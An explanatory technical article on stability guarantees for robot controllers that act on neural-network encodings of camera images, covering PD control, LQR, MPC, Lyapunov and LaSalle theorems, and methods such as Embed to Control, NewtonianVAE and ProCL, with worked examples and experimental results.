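# Stability guarantees for robot controllers that act on learned representations of camera images

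## How a robot is controlled from camera images, and what stability means

Vision-based control means steering a machine from camera images instead of from sensors in its joints. It is useful when a camera can film the machine but no sensor measures its position. Classical control laws act on short lists of numbers, such as the angle and angular velocity that describe a swinging pendulum, but a black-and-white image of that pendulum at 48 by 48 pixels contains 2,304 numbers. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers and apply a control law to those. Stability here means that the machine comes to rest where its user wants it and returns there after a push. Aleksandr Lyapunov published a general method for analyzing stability in 1892, but it is harder to apply when the control law acts on a learned compression of the images.

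### The parts of the loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. It may be a robot arm, or a cart with a pole balanced on top. The positions and joint angles of the plant make up its configuration, and the configuration together with the velocities makes up its physical state, x(t) at time step t. A control input u(t), such as a motor torque, moves the plant to its next state:

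x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A camera turns the physical state into an image. The encoder, a learned function that is usually a neural network, maps one image or a few consecutive images to the latent state z(t), a short list of numbers. A second learned function, the latent dynamics model F, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the input u(t): z(t+1) ≈ F(z(t), u(t)). The control law computes the input from the latent state and a target, z_goal, which the user can supply by encoding an image of the plant in the desired position. The motors apply the input, the plant moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats.

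If the control law is a fixed formula, the latent dynamics model is used before the robot runs, to train the encoder or design the law, but not during operation. Only a controller that plans ahead uses the model at every step.

A single image shows at most the robot's configuration, not its velocity. A pendulum photographed at ten degrees from the vertical looks the same whether it is swinging left, swinging right or momentarily still, but each case requires a different control input. *Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015) solved this problem for a simulated pendulum by stacking two consecutive images as the encoder's input, leaving the network to learn how to extract the velocity from them.

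Two later methods build the velocity in. Jaques, Burke and Hospedales (2020), in *NewtonianVAE*, and Wang, Kobilarov and Hager (2021), in *Learn Proportional Derivative Controllable Latent Space from Pixels*, both encode each image separately into a latent configuration h(t) and then take the difference:

v(t) = (h(t) − h(t−1)) / Δt

where Δt is the time between frames. This makes v the rate of change of h by construction, which a network with two stacked images need not deliver. The price is noise. If each encoded angle can be wrong by 0.01 radians and the frames are 0.05 seconds apart, the velocity can be wrong by 0.4 radians per second. The estimate is also an average over the last interval, so it lags slightly behind the motion.

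### PD control, LQR and MPC

The simplest of the three laws that recur in this field is proportional-derivative (PD) control. Its output is a gain times the error plus a gain times the error's rate of change. In the latent coordinates above it reads

u(t) = Kp (h_goal − h(t)) + Kd (v_goal − v(t))

and v_goal is zero when the task is to reach a position and stop there. The proportional gain Kp acts like a spring that pulls the plant towards the target, the derivative gain Kd like a damper that resists motion. Industrial controllers often add a third term, proportional to the accumulated error, which makes the law PID. The computation is trivial: a subtraction and a multiplication for each gain.

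The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) starts from a linear model, z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t), and a quadratic cost, the sum over time of zᵀQz + uᵀRu. The matrices Q and R set the price of being away from the target (here at zero) and the price of effort. Solving a matrix equation named after Riccati gives a matrix P, and from it the feedback with the lowest cost,

u = −K z, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

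The designer computes K once, in advance. If the plant is nonlinear, the linear model approximates it near the target. DFKI's *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)*, for example, uses such an approximation to balance a double pendulum upright.

Model-predictive control (MPC) plans while the robot runs. At every step it uses the model to plan a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies only the first, and plans again from the next observation. It can respect limits on force or position, which neither PD control nor LQR does by itself, and it has its own stability theory. Near the target, MPC and LQR can give the same feedback. Abduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, point out that MPC applies exactly the LQR feedback wherever no limit is active, provided that the model is linear and the Riccati matrix P weights the penalty on the plan's final state.

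### Latent models made for planning

The first well-known latent models for control from images served planners of the MPC type. Embed to Control (E2C), the method of Watter and colleagues, has three networks. An encoder maps images to latent states, a decoder maps latent states back to images, and a transition network computes for each latent state its own matrices A and B and an offset o, so that

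z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) + o

holds in the neighbourhood. Such a model is locally linear: the matrices may differ from place to place, but close to any one point the motion follows a linear rule.

Watter and colleagues trained the networks on triples of an image, an input and the image that followed, using 15,000 triples for the pendulum. The loss penalises errors in the decoder's reconstruction of the current image from the latent state and of the next image from the predicted latent state. A further term pulls the predicted latent state towards the one that the encoder computes from the actual next image. A planner uses each predicted latent state to compute the next. Without the further term, the model can predict a latent state that decodes into a reasonable image but that the encoder would never produce from any image. The next prediction then starts from a state where the model has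 no training data. When the researchers removed the term, success at swinging the pendulum up from rest and balancing it fell from 90% to zero.

The controller used iterative LQR, which linearises the model along a guessed trajectory, solves the resulting LQR problem, improves the guess and repeats. On the pendulum, it made a new plan from each new image, as in MPC. The cost was quadratic in the distance between the latent state and the encoded goal image.

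In *Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control*, Shu, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) removed the decoder, arguing that predicting whole images is hard and that the controller never uses the predicted images. Their method, PC3, is named after the three parts of its loss: predictive coding, consistency and curvature.

Predictive coding tests whether the model can match an encoded next image to the latent state and input that preceded it. Given a batch of candidate pairs of latent state and input, the model must assign the next latent state a higher probability under the true pair than under the others. This forces the encoder to keep information that helps to identify the right pair, but the predictions can still be inaccurate. Shu and colleagues show this with a toy case in which the state is always 1 or −1. A model that predicts 1,000 and −1,000 does very well on the test, because its error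 is still smaller for the right predecessor than for the wrong one. The consistency loss corrects this by rewarding accurate prediction of the next latent state. The curvature loss penalises the model where a linear approximation fits badly.

They removed these parts one at a time and measured the share of time that a simulated pendulum spent in the goal region. Removing the consistency loss reduced that share from 99% to 31% for balancing. Removing the curvature loss reduced it only to 97% for balancing, but from 58% to 22% for swing-up. Swing-up takes the pendulum through a wide range of angles, where a poor linear approximation harms performance more.

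Both methods train the latent space for prediction and easy linearisation. This suits a controller that computes its inputs from matrices A and B, which it gets anew from the model at every step. A PD law instead uses gains that the designer fixed beforehand, and neither training loss depends on those gains. A latent space is PD-controllable if a PD law acting in it drives the plant to the state shown in a goal image. Jaques and colleagues found that the latent space of an E2C model, trained on a point mass moving in a plane, was not PD-controllable. Two of its four coordinates tracked the true position well, but a proportional law acting on those two did not bring the mass to the goal.

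### Stability and Lyapunov's theorem

Stability is a property of an equilibrium, a state in which the plant remains if it starts there. For a controlled robot, the equilibrium of interest is the target, and it is convenient to shift coordinates so that the target is zero. The target is stable if, for any distance, however small, the plant always stays within that distance of the target provided it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. It is exponentially stable if the distance to the target also shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential.

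"Close enough" can mean a very small distance. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the plant reaches the target. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example, dx/dt = −x + x³. Near zero, the first term dominates and x shrinks toward zero. If x starts or is pushed above 1 or below −1, the cubic term dominates and x diverges to infinity. The target at zero is therefore asymptotically stable, with a region of attraction between −1 and 1.

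Lyapunov's theorem makes it possible to check these definitions without writing down the plant's trajectories, which nobody can do for most plants. Suppose a smooth function V of the state is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in some region around it. If V never increases along the motion within that region, the target is stable. If V strictly decreases everywhere in the region except at the target, the target is asymptotically stable. Engineers call such a V a Lyapunov function.

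The states where V is below some small value form a set around the target. A trajectory that starts inside this set cannot leave, because V would have to rise for it to cross the boundary. If V strictly falls, the trajectory must converge to the target. Any bounded set {V ≤ ρ} on which V strictly falls, except at the target, therefore lies inside the region of attraction. In Tedrake's example, V = x²/2 gives dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so this function recovers the whole region of attraction. Showing that the target attracts every state also requires V to grow without bound as the state moves away from the target.

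Digital controllers work in steps, so the change in V from one step to the next replaces the derivative. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) states the definitions and Lyapunov's method in this form.

Energy is the natural candidate for V in a mechanical system, but it usually fails the strict version of the test. A pendulum, for example, loses energy to friction only while it moves, so dV/dt is momentarily zero at the top of each swing. LaSalle's theorem covers such cases. If V never increases and the trajectories stay bounded, the state converges to the largest invariant set within the set of states where dV/dt = 0. An invariant set is one that the motion never leaves once inside. To prove convergence to the target, it is then enough to show that the plant cannot remain in states where dV/dt = 0 unless it is at the target.

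### A unit mass under PD control

The smallest useful example is a mass of one kilogram on a frictionless track, with position h, velocity v and target h = 0. The controller receives the true position and velocity, with no camera and no encoder. Newton's law with the PD law as the force is

dh/dt = v

dv/dt = u = −Kp h − Kd v

with both gains positive. As a candidate take V = h² + v²/Kp. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it grows without bound. Up to a factor of Kp/2 it is the energy of a mass on a spring of stiffness Kp. Its rate of change is

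dV/dt = 2h·v + (2v/Kp)(−Kp h − Kd v)

= 2hv − 2hv − 2(Kd/Kp) v²

= −2(Kd/Kp) v²

The two terms in hv cancel. The remainder is never positive, so V never increases and the target is stable. But the remainder is zero whenever v = 0, however far the mass is from the target, so Lyapunov's theorem alone does not prove that the mass converges to it.

LaSalle's theorem proves that the mass converges to the target from every starting state, for every positive Kp and Kd, because the mass can stay at v = 0 only at the target. Staying at v = 0 requires zero acceleration, and when v = 0 the acceleration is −Kp h, which is zero only at h = 0.

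The damping term makes the mass settle at the target. With Kp = 10 and Kd = 2, a mass released at rest from h = 1 starts with V = 1 and dV/dt = 0. It crosses the target and comes momentarily to rest at about h = −0.35 after 1.05 seconds, where V is about 0.12 and dV/dt is again zero. Each later swing shrinks by the same ratio. With Kd = 0, V would stay at 1 and the mass would oscillate between 1 and −1 forever, so the target would be stable but not asymptotically stable.

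The proof assumes continuous time, but a camera delivers separate frames. Suppose the controller updates its force every 0.1 seconds and holds it constant in between. During the first step, the mass released at h = 1 moves to h = 0.95 and reaches v = −1, and V rises from 1 to 1.0025. The loop still converges at this frame rate, but V = h² + v²/Kp is no longer a Lyapunov function for it, so a proof would need a slightly different one. An increase in a particular V therefore shows only that this V cannot prove the loop stable, not that the loop is unstable.

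### The latent loop and the deployed loop

Lyapunov's theorem applies to a closed loop of plant and controller. A learned encoder introduces a second closed loop, which is easy to confuse with the first.

In the latent loop, the latent dynamics model takes the place of the plant. The control law computes an input from z(t), the model predicts z(t+1), the law acts on the prediction, and so on, without any image after the first. In the deployed loop the real plant moves, the camera records it, and the encoder computes each latent state afresh. Abuduweili and Liu write out both for a linear latent model with LQR feedback:

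latent loop: z(t+1) = (A − BK) z(t)

deployed loop: x(t+1) = f(x(t), −K Φ(x(t)))

Here Φ is their encoder, which receives the measured physical state and no images. The first loop is a known matrix, and a computer can check its stability in a fraction of a second. The second loop contains the true dynamics f, which nobody knows exactly.

The two would agree if the model's prediction always equalled the encoding of the plant's actual next state. In general it does not, and near an unstable equilibrium a small discrepancy can determine whether the system recovers. Abduweili and Liu show this on a simulated cart with two poles. From a tilt of 0.6 degrees, the latent loop of a conventionally trained model recovers, but the simulated plant falls over under the same feedback.

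Sometimes the encoder drops part of the state. For example, a plant might have two independent coordinates, one that halves at each step and one that grows by 10%, and the encoder might output only the first. The latent state then shrinks toward zero, and a Lyapunov function for the latent loop is easy to find, but after 50 steps the second coordinate is more than a hundred times its initial size. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) describes the general case for linear plants and affine encoders of observations, in which a controller can drive the latent state to zero while the physical state diverges. This happens because the encoder maps an unstable mode to zero. An unstable mode is a direction in which small deviations grow unless feedback corrects them.

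### Four strengths of claim

Researchers use the word "stable" for very different kinds of results. The weakest sense is success in trials. Watter and colleagues call E2C's swing-up and balancing of the pendulum stable, based on trials in which the pendulum reached the goal and stayed near it from 27 of 30 starting positions (90%). An advantage of such trials is that they test the deployed loop, with the encoder acting on images, though here the images and the plant were both simulated. But they cover only the starting positions the researchers tried. Even if those were a random sample, 27 successes in 30 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

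A training loss can also favour stability. Wang and colleagues, whose encoder receives two consecutive images, choose a quadratic V on the latent space and penalise the encoder whenever V increases over a sampled transition. The average of these increases is the empirical Lyapunov risk. They describe this as "enforcing" PD-controllability, but "encouraging" would be more accurate, because the risk is one term in a sum and the optimiser can accept a higher risk to reduce the other terms. Even if the risk is zero, V could still increase between the samples. The method also assumes that a PD law can control the plant.

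*Reduced-order Control and Geometric Structure of Learned Lagrangian Latent Dynamics* (2026) constructs a Lyapunov function for a controlled latent model and uses it to prove that, near the target, the latent state obeys ‖x(t)‖ ≤ c e^(−λt) ‖x(0)‖, with explicit constants c and λ. This is local exponential stability of what the paper calls the nominal latent closed loop, where "nominal" means that the latent model is assumed to be exact. The inequality bounds the latent state, whether that state came from a camera or from joint sensors, but does not by itself bound the robot's motion. As the falling cart-pole suggests, someone about to switch on the motors may find this proof less useful than 30 successful trials.

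The strongest claim is a proof about the deployed loop, which needs an assumption linking the latent model to the plant. Abuduweili and Liu assume that, at the target, the controlled latent model matches the encoded state's motion under the real closed loop to first order. They prove that if this holds and the latent loop is stable, the target is locally exponentially stable on the real plant. The same is true for an approximate match if the error is small enough. The theorem applies in a neighbourhood of unspecified size around the target. It does not account for errors in reading camera images, because the encoder receives the measured state.

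## Latent spaces that a proportional-derivative controller can steer

Jaques and colleagues designed NewtonianVAE so that a robot could move to a goal image without planning. Its encoder takes one camera image at a time, and its latent dynamics model has the form of Newton's second law. This structure makes the latent model easy to control, so a proportional or PD controller with fixed gains can act directly on the latent state. Training uses images and the accompanying motor inputs, without measurements of the robot's position. The paper gives no proof about how the controller behaves on the robot, but tests this in experiments.

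### What P-controllability means

To test a latent space, Jaques and colleagues choose a random starting state and a random goal for the plant and encode an image of the goal as h_goal. At every step they then apply the proportional law

u(t) = Kp (h_goal − h(t))

where h(t) is the latent configuration encoded from the current image. They call the latent space P-controllable if the plant moves to the goal in the limit of many time steps. PD-controllable means the same with a PD law in place of the proportional one. Both terms describe the deployed loop.

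PD-controllability is defined as a property of the latent space, but whether it holds also depends on the plant and the gain. For example, a frictionless mass on a track oscillates forever under proportional control alone, so even an encoder that recovered its exact position from every image would produce a latent space that is PD-controllable but not P-controllable.

Controllability in control theory differs from P-controllability. A plant is controllable if some sequence of inputs, however complicated, takes it from any state to any other in finite time. For a linear model z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) with n latent coordinates, this holds when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The frictionless mass is controllable because it can be pushed towards the target for half the distance and braked for the other half. It fails the test for P-controllability only because a proportional law always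 brakes too late.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Linear Quadratic Regulator for Robotic Control Tasks*, build controllability in the control-theory sense into a latent model by fixing its linear dynamics to the Brunovsky form. In this form the coordinates are arranged in chains. Each input drives the last coordinate of a chain, and each coordinate drives the one before it. In continuous time, a chain of two coordinates is the frictionless mass. LQR can stabilise such a chain because it feeds back every coordinate, including the one that corresponds to velocity. On simulated robots, the method controlled about as well as gradient-based optimisation, with much less computation.

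A latent space can look well ordered and still not be P-controllable, as with the E2C model of the point mass. Jaques and colleagues had to plot every pair of latent coordinates against the true positions to find the two that tracked the mass's position. Such plots show whether nearby positions have nearby codes, but not whether a positive input increases the matching latent coordinate, which the control law requires.

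If the encoder returns −x instead of x, a plot of latent against true position is a perfect straight line, but the control law pushes the mass away from the goal at every step. An encoder that rotates the true position can also make the loop unstable. For a unit mass moving in a plane with a friction coefficient of 1 and a gain of 8, the loop is stable for rotations of up to about 20 degrees and unstable beyond that, because part of the force then drives the mass sideways around the goal.

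### Newton's second law in the latent space

A variational autoencoder, the "VAE" in the name, consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over latent states instead of a single point. In NewtonianVAE this distribution covers only the latent configuration h. The model computes the velocity v from consecutive configurations, as before, and predicts the next configuration from

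v(t+1) = v(t) + Δt (A h(t) + B v(t) + C u(t))

h(t+1) = h(t) + Δt v(t+1), plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Here A multiplies the configuration, B the velocity and C the input, unlike in LQR. A small neural network computes these three diagonal matrices at each step from the current configuration, velocity and input. The diagonal entries of B must be negative and those of C positive, while those of A can have either sign.

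Training maximises the average of

log p(I(t+1) | ĥ(t+1)) − KL( q(h | I(t+1)) ‖ p(h | h(t), v(t), u(t)) )

where I(t+1) is the next image and ĥ(t+1) is the configuration that the model predicts for it. The logarithm rewards a decoder that reconstructs the next image from this prediction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It penalises a gap between q, the encoder's output for the next image, and p, the model's prediction. An encoder that merely described each image well in isolation would score badly, because the decoder only ever receives configurations that have passed through the Newtonian update. In the experiments the model predicted two steps ahead instead of one, which strengthens this pressure.

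Because h comes from a single image, it cannot depend on the plant's velocity, and one photograph is enough to specify a goal. Because C is diagonal, each motor drives one latent coordinate. This discourages rotations, and nobody has to search through plots to find which coordinate a motor drives, since the first motor drives the first coordinate. However, the latent configuration must have exactly as many coordinates as the plant has inputs. The positive sign of C discourages mirror images, and the negative sign of B gives the latent model friction.

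### What the constraints achieve

With one coordinate and constant coefficients, it is possible to work out exactly what the signs achieve. Write a, −b and c for the entries of A, B and C. In continuous time, the latent loop under proportional control is

d²h/dt² = a h − b v + c Kp (h_goal − h)

The closed-loop system is asymptotically stable exactly when b > 0 and c Kp > a. The sign of B guarantees that b > 0. Since c is positive, the designer can satisfy the second condition by raising the proportional gain Kp.

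The loop does not necessarily settle at the goal, however. It comes to rest where the term a h balances the control force, at

h = h_goal · c Kp / (c Kp − a)

With a = 1, c Kp = 8 and the goal at 1, the system comes to rest at 1.14. An integral term in the control law removes this offset. Jaques and colleagues call PID control "trivially achievable" once proportional control works, which is true if the added gains are small enough. When a = 0, the integral gain Ki must stay below (b + c Kd) Kp. For a frictionless mass with no derivative term, this bound is zero, so any positive Ki makes the loop diverge.

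The frictionless mass corresponds to a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, which the constraint on B excludes. If the latent model is iterated with these values under proportional control, it is stable but not asymptotically stable, and the swings keep a constant size, provided that Kp Δt² is below 4. Suppose instead that a camera films a real frictionless mass, with a frame every 0.1 seconds, a constant force between frames and Kp = 10. Each force then responds to a position that is already out of date. The deployed loop is therefore unstable even with a perfect encoder, and the swings grow by about 2.5% per frame, doubling in just under three seconds.

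In the actual model the coefficients vary, which leaves a gap in the argument. The network that outputs A also receives the input u, so the term A h could in principle outweigh C u. With c = 1, an entry a = −2u/h makes the total acceleration −u, and the motor pushes the coordinate the wrong way even though c is positive. A small network could hardly produce this function near h = 0, where it becomes infinite, and nothing in the experiments suggests that training finds it. Still, the constraint on C encourages motion in the right direction without guaranteeing it. Fixing A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1 would close the gap, but every plant would then be modelled as a frictionless mass.

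### A sign error in the printed control law

Anyone who implements the method from the paper should change the sign of the derivative term. In their equation 1, Jaques and colleagues print it as

+Kd (h(t) − h(t−1)) / Δt

For a fixed goal, the error h_goal − h changes at the rate −v, so the derivative term should be −Kd·v. As printed, with a positive Kd, the term pushes the plant in the direction it is already moving. With the paper's gains of Kp = 8 and Kd = 0.5 and no integral term, the oscillations of a frictionless unit mass would double in amplitude about every 2.8 seconds.

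The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The same paper's formula for following a path has a minus sign, and the PD law of Wang and colleagues acts on the target velocity minus the current one. *Input-to-State Stable Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2024), which also describes PID control on encoded images, uses the negative latent velocity. The good experimental results do not show which sign the code used, because a plant with enough friction of its own would converge with either sign. The paper also has a plus sign before the KL term in its training objective, where an objective to be maximised needs a minus.

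### Results on simulated robots

Jaques and colleagues trained the model on three simulated systems: a point mass that moves in a plane, a two-joint arm called Reacher, and a Fetch robot arm that moves in three dimensions and partly blocks the camera's view of itself. They restricted Reacher's joints so that each position of its tip corresponded to only one arm configuration. For each system they recorded 1,000 sequences of random inputs, with 100 steps per sequence for the point mass and Reacher and 30 for Fetch. The encoder received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

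NewtonianVAE was compared with E2C, with a VAE that has no dynamics model, and with a version of NewtonianVAE whose matrices A, B and C were full and had no sign constraints. This unrestricted version is the most useful comparison because it keeps the division into position and velocity and drops only the constraints on the matrices. Its latent space for the point mass looked well ordered, but proportional control diverged, as it did with E2C and the plain VAE. With the constraints, the latent coordinates lined up with the point mass's horizontal and vertical position and with Reacher's two joint angles, and proportional control brought all three systems to their goals. Because the unrestricted version dropped both the diagonal form and the sign constraints, the result does not show which matters more.

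For the point mass and Reacher, the researchers also plotted the distance to the goal, measured in the simulator's true state, over 50 episodes. Under the same control law, the plant converged with NewtonianVAE but not with the other latent spaces, though planning with MPC could still stabilise it. These runs used the full PID law with Ki = 2, so the evidence for pure proportional control comes from the example trajectories. For the Fetch arm, the researchers showed only example trajectories.

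When Wang and colleagues tested the original trained models with the original gains, the controller also converged, but it oscillated more near the target than in their own latent space. The gains may explain part of this. On a frictionless unit mass, without the integral term, the original gains of Kp = 8 and Kd = 0.5 give a damping ratio of 0.09, whereas Wang and colleagues' gains of Kp = 10 and Kd = 2 give 0.32. Oscillation disappears at a ratio of 1. The comparison is rough because the scale of a latent space changes the effective gains.

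### Imitation from one demonstration

In a P-controllable latent space, a robot can learn a task from a demonstration by inferring which goals the demonstrator was moving toward. Jaques and colleagues tried this on a task in which Reacher must touch three coloured balls in a fixed order. They encoded the demonstration images and fitted several proportional laws to the encoded demonstration, each with its own goal and gain, along with a function that selects the law for each region of the latent space. The robot uses the order in which the demonstration visits the goals to determine when to switch. A person can check each goal by using the decoder to turn it back into an image.

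The competing method was an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) trained to reproduce the demonstrated inputs from the same latent states. The arm earned one point for each ball where it nearly stopped. The noisy runs added random torques with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the average score out of 3 over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | Switching P-control | LSTM | Switching P-control, with noise | LSTM, with noise |
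|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.06 | 1.23 |

Without noise, proportional control needs fewer demonstrations than the LSTM, but the LSTM performs as well once it has ten. When noise is added, proportional control still performs better at 100 demonstrations. A proportional law pushes the arm back towards the goal from wherever the noise has taken it, while the LSTM has to act in states that may not appear in the demonstrations. More demonstrations do not help the proportional laws, presumably because one is enough to identify the three goals. A third method, generative adversarial imitation learning, received the true joint states instead of images and scored only 0.62 with 100 demonstrations.

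The researchers also drew a letter G as a path in two latent coordinates of the Fetch arm and fitted a PD law, with an additional learned force, to this path. The simulated arm traced the letter in four seconds.

### From recorded frames to a USB socket

Jaques and colleagues also worked with images of a real robot, but they did not control it. A PR2 robot moved one arm between six objects in preprogrammed motions while a camera on its head filmed the scene. They trained NewtonianVAE on 636 frames and fitted the switching proportional laws to 100 others. From these laws, they correctly identified the six goals and the part of the motion that led to each, even though some joints were out of view in some frames. Because they had so little data, they fixed A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, which is the frictionless mass. The lack of damping did not matter for finding goals in a recording.

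In *Tactile-Sensitive NewtonianVAE for High-Accuracy Industrial Connector Insertion* (Okumura, Nishio and Taniguchi, 2022), a group at Panasonic used closed-loop control to make a UR5e robot arm plug in a USB connector that it could be holding up to 3 mm off centre. A camera near the gripper filmed the socket, and the encoder turned each image into a two-dimensional latent position. A tactile sensor in one finger recorded how the plug sat in the grip by filming the deformation of a soft gel. A second network used this tactile image to predict the latent goal, the position directly above the socket. The control law had no access to the arm's joint angles or position.

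Collecting the data took 300 seconds of robot time and no labelling. Each of the 30 episodes started with the plug in the socket, so the first camera image showed the correct goal for that grip. The arm then pulled the plug straight up and moved at random above the socket for ten seconds.

Okumura and colleagues changed the meaning of the input. In their system u is a velocity, which the arm's built-in controller carries out, and the latent model becomes

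h(t+1) = h(t) + Δt u(t)

This plant has no momentum, so the controller needs no derivative term. Under u = α (h_goal − h), each step multiplies the error by 1 − αΔt. The experiment used α = 1 and 20 steps per second, so the error falls by 5% per step and goes from 3 mm to 0.3 mm in a little over two seconds. Because the built-in controller handles inertia and friction, the experiment is good evidence for steering a velocity-controlled arm from images but little evidence about computing torques from them, which requires high-speed vision for arms with many joints, as Jaques and colleagues note.

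The arm inserted the plug in 40 of 40 attempts, with an average positioning error of 0.3 mm. That result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 91%. The best competing method succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, using one network to estimate the goal position from the camera image and another to correct for the grip. Three variants of the original NewtonianVAE each failed all 10 attempts, missing by far more than 50 mm.

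The main cause of these failures seems to be σ, which sets the noise in the latent model's prediction of each movement. The original variants used σ = 1, which corresponds to one metre when latent and physical units match. The arm moved at most 5 mm per step along each axis during data collection. If the encoder's output did not reflect a 5 mm movement at all, and had the same spread as the prediction, the KL term would be (0.005)²/(2σ²), or about 0.00001 for σ = 1, which is too small to have much effect on training. Okumura and colleagues set σ to 0.1 mm, the arm's rated repeatability, which raises the same penalty to 1,250.

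When the researchers restored σ = 1 in their own model and changed nothing else, it also failed in all 10 attempts. The model also failed without an additional loss term that keeps the predicted goals within the known range of grip errors. So constraints on the matrices alone were not enough to make a latent space P-controllable on this robot. The researchers did not test the original acceleration model with the smaller σ, so that change alone might have made it work.

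### Packing boxes, and work since

Kato, Okumura and Taniguchi (2023), in *World-Model-Based Control for Industrial box-packing of Multiple Objects using NewtonianVAE*, replaced the tactile sensor with a second ordinary camera, because suction grippers have no fingers to mount the sensor on. The camera films the object in the gripper, and a network predicts the latent goal from that image. A proportional law again sent velocity commands to a UR3e arm. After training on 1,200 transitions for each product, the system placed one type of package with an average error of 2.22 mm and another with 1.18 mm, compared with about 6 mm for the competing method.

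The arm then filled boxes by placing four packages beside one already there. It succeeded at every stage in up to ten trials, without extra training for the later stages. Kato and colleagues cropped the camera images to make each new gap look like the one in the training data, so the encoder gave it a similar latent position. The competing method failed more often with each package because errors from one placement carried over to the next. The objects had to be well balanced, since the system controls only two horizontal directions and cannot correct a tilt.

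This line of work has remained small, and the citation database Scopus lists 17 citations of Jaques and colleagues. In *Force Generative Imitation Learning*, Sato, Tsuji and Sakaino (2026) acknowledge that the approach has a high success rate at plug insertion but consider it hard to extend to diverse behaviours. They avoided an image-based latent space and instead applied PID corrections to a network that converts joint angles, velocities and torques into force commands for writing on a whiteboard. The corrections converged when the network had no memory but not when it was an LSTM.

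This result is a reason for caution about one planned extension of the USB system. Okumura and colleagues want to add memory to the encoder because the controller fails when something blocks the camera's view of the socket. Memory would help the encoder during these interruptions, but it would also add another state to the feedback loop, and the simple calculation with the factor 1 − αΔt does not cover that state.

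Recent latent models for planning use some of the same structure. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (Zoabi, Ali and Wolf, 2026) also computes the latent configuration from a single image and the velocity from the difference between consecutive ones. It constrains the input matrix too, so that an input of a given size always moves the latent state by the same distance. With an unconstrained matrix, the encoder's scale drifted during training. Replacing the structured dynamics with an ordinary neural network reduced the success rate by about eight percentage points on each of two simulated tasks.

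Their controller is nevertheless a planner, which simulates many input sequences and selects the best. A PD law would not fit this latent space the way it fits NewtonianVAE's, because the latent configuration has between 32 and 192 coordinates for only a handful of inputs, and the direction in which each input moves it changes from state to state. Multiplying the latent error by the transpose of the input matrix would give a kind of proportional law, but Zoabi and colleagues report no test of one. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) also keeps the planner and uses structured latent dynamics to reduce the computation it needs.

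*Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) is the recent work closest to the switching proportional laws. It chains goal-directed controllers in a latent space of camera images to carry out long manipulation tasks on a real robot. The local controller is learned and has no fixed gains. A chain works only if each controller brings the robot to a state from which the next can succeed, so the method estimates which goals are reachable by running the controller inside the learned model and counting the steps it takes to reach each goal. These estimates can be wrong wherever the model and the robot differ.

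## Training an encoder with a Lyapunov condition

Unlike NewtonianVAE, Wang and colleagues' method, ProCL, uses the PD control law during training. ProCL fixes the PD gains and a candidate Lyapunov function V in advance, then trains the encoder so that V decreases under that law. Each latent state comes from two consecutive camera images, and training uses only images and the inputs applied between them, with no measured positions. The rest of the training follows PC3, the decoder-free method of Shu and colleagues.

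### From learned Lyapunov functions to learned coordinates

The Lyapunov part of the loss comes from research without cameras. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a controller and a neural network V together, both as functions of the physical state. Their loss, the empirical Lyapunov risk, measures how badly V violates Lyapunov's conditions on a set of sampled states:

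risk = average of [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) ] + V(0)²

The first term of the risk penalises states where V is negative, the second penalises states where V rises, and the last penalises a nonzero V at the target. A true Lyapunov function has zero risk. To compute dV/dt, the method needs the plant's equations of motion.

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, dropped that requirement. They estimated the rate of change of V from two consecutive measured states, s and s′, as (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt. This works for an unknown plant, but whenever training changes the controller, the closed loop changes too, and old recordings no longer show how V behaves. Chang and Gao describe their method as "not very sample-efficient" for this reason.

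ProCL uses a neural network to learn the coordinates and keeps V and the controller fixed, whereas the two earlier methods take the coordinates as given and learn V and the controller. In ProCL, the controller is a PD law and V is a quadratic function with positive weights. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so two of the three terms in the risk disappear, leaving only the penalty on a rising V.

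### The loss and the pseudo-target

ProCL splits the latent state into a configuration h and a velocity v, as NewtonianVAE does. With z = (h, v) and a target z* = (h*, v*), the candidate is

V(z) = (z − z*)ᵀ Q (z − z*)

Wang and colleagues use a weight of 1 for position and 0.1 for velocity. For a plant with one coordinate this gives

V = (h − h*)² + 0.1 (v − v*)²

The training compares V before and after a recorded step, with the same target both times:

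rate = ( V(z(t+1)) − V(z(t)) ) / Δt

loss = max(0, rate)

A falling V costs nothing, however slowly it falls, and a rising V costs in proportion to its rate.

The recorded inputs are random, however, and under random inputs there is no reason for V to fall towards any particular goal. Driving the plant with the PD law instead would require new recordings each time the encoder changed. ProCL avoids this by working backwards from the input. It takes the recorded u(t) and computes a target for which the PD law would have issued exactly that input. Solving the PD law for the target's position gives

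h* = h(t) + ( u(t) − Kd (v* − v(t)) ) / Kp

The pair (h*, v*) is the pseudo-target. It turns any random transition into one step of PD control towards some target. Recomputing it when the encoder changes takes almost no compute, so the same recordings remain useful throughout training.

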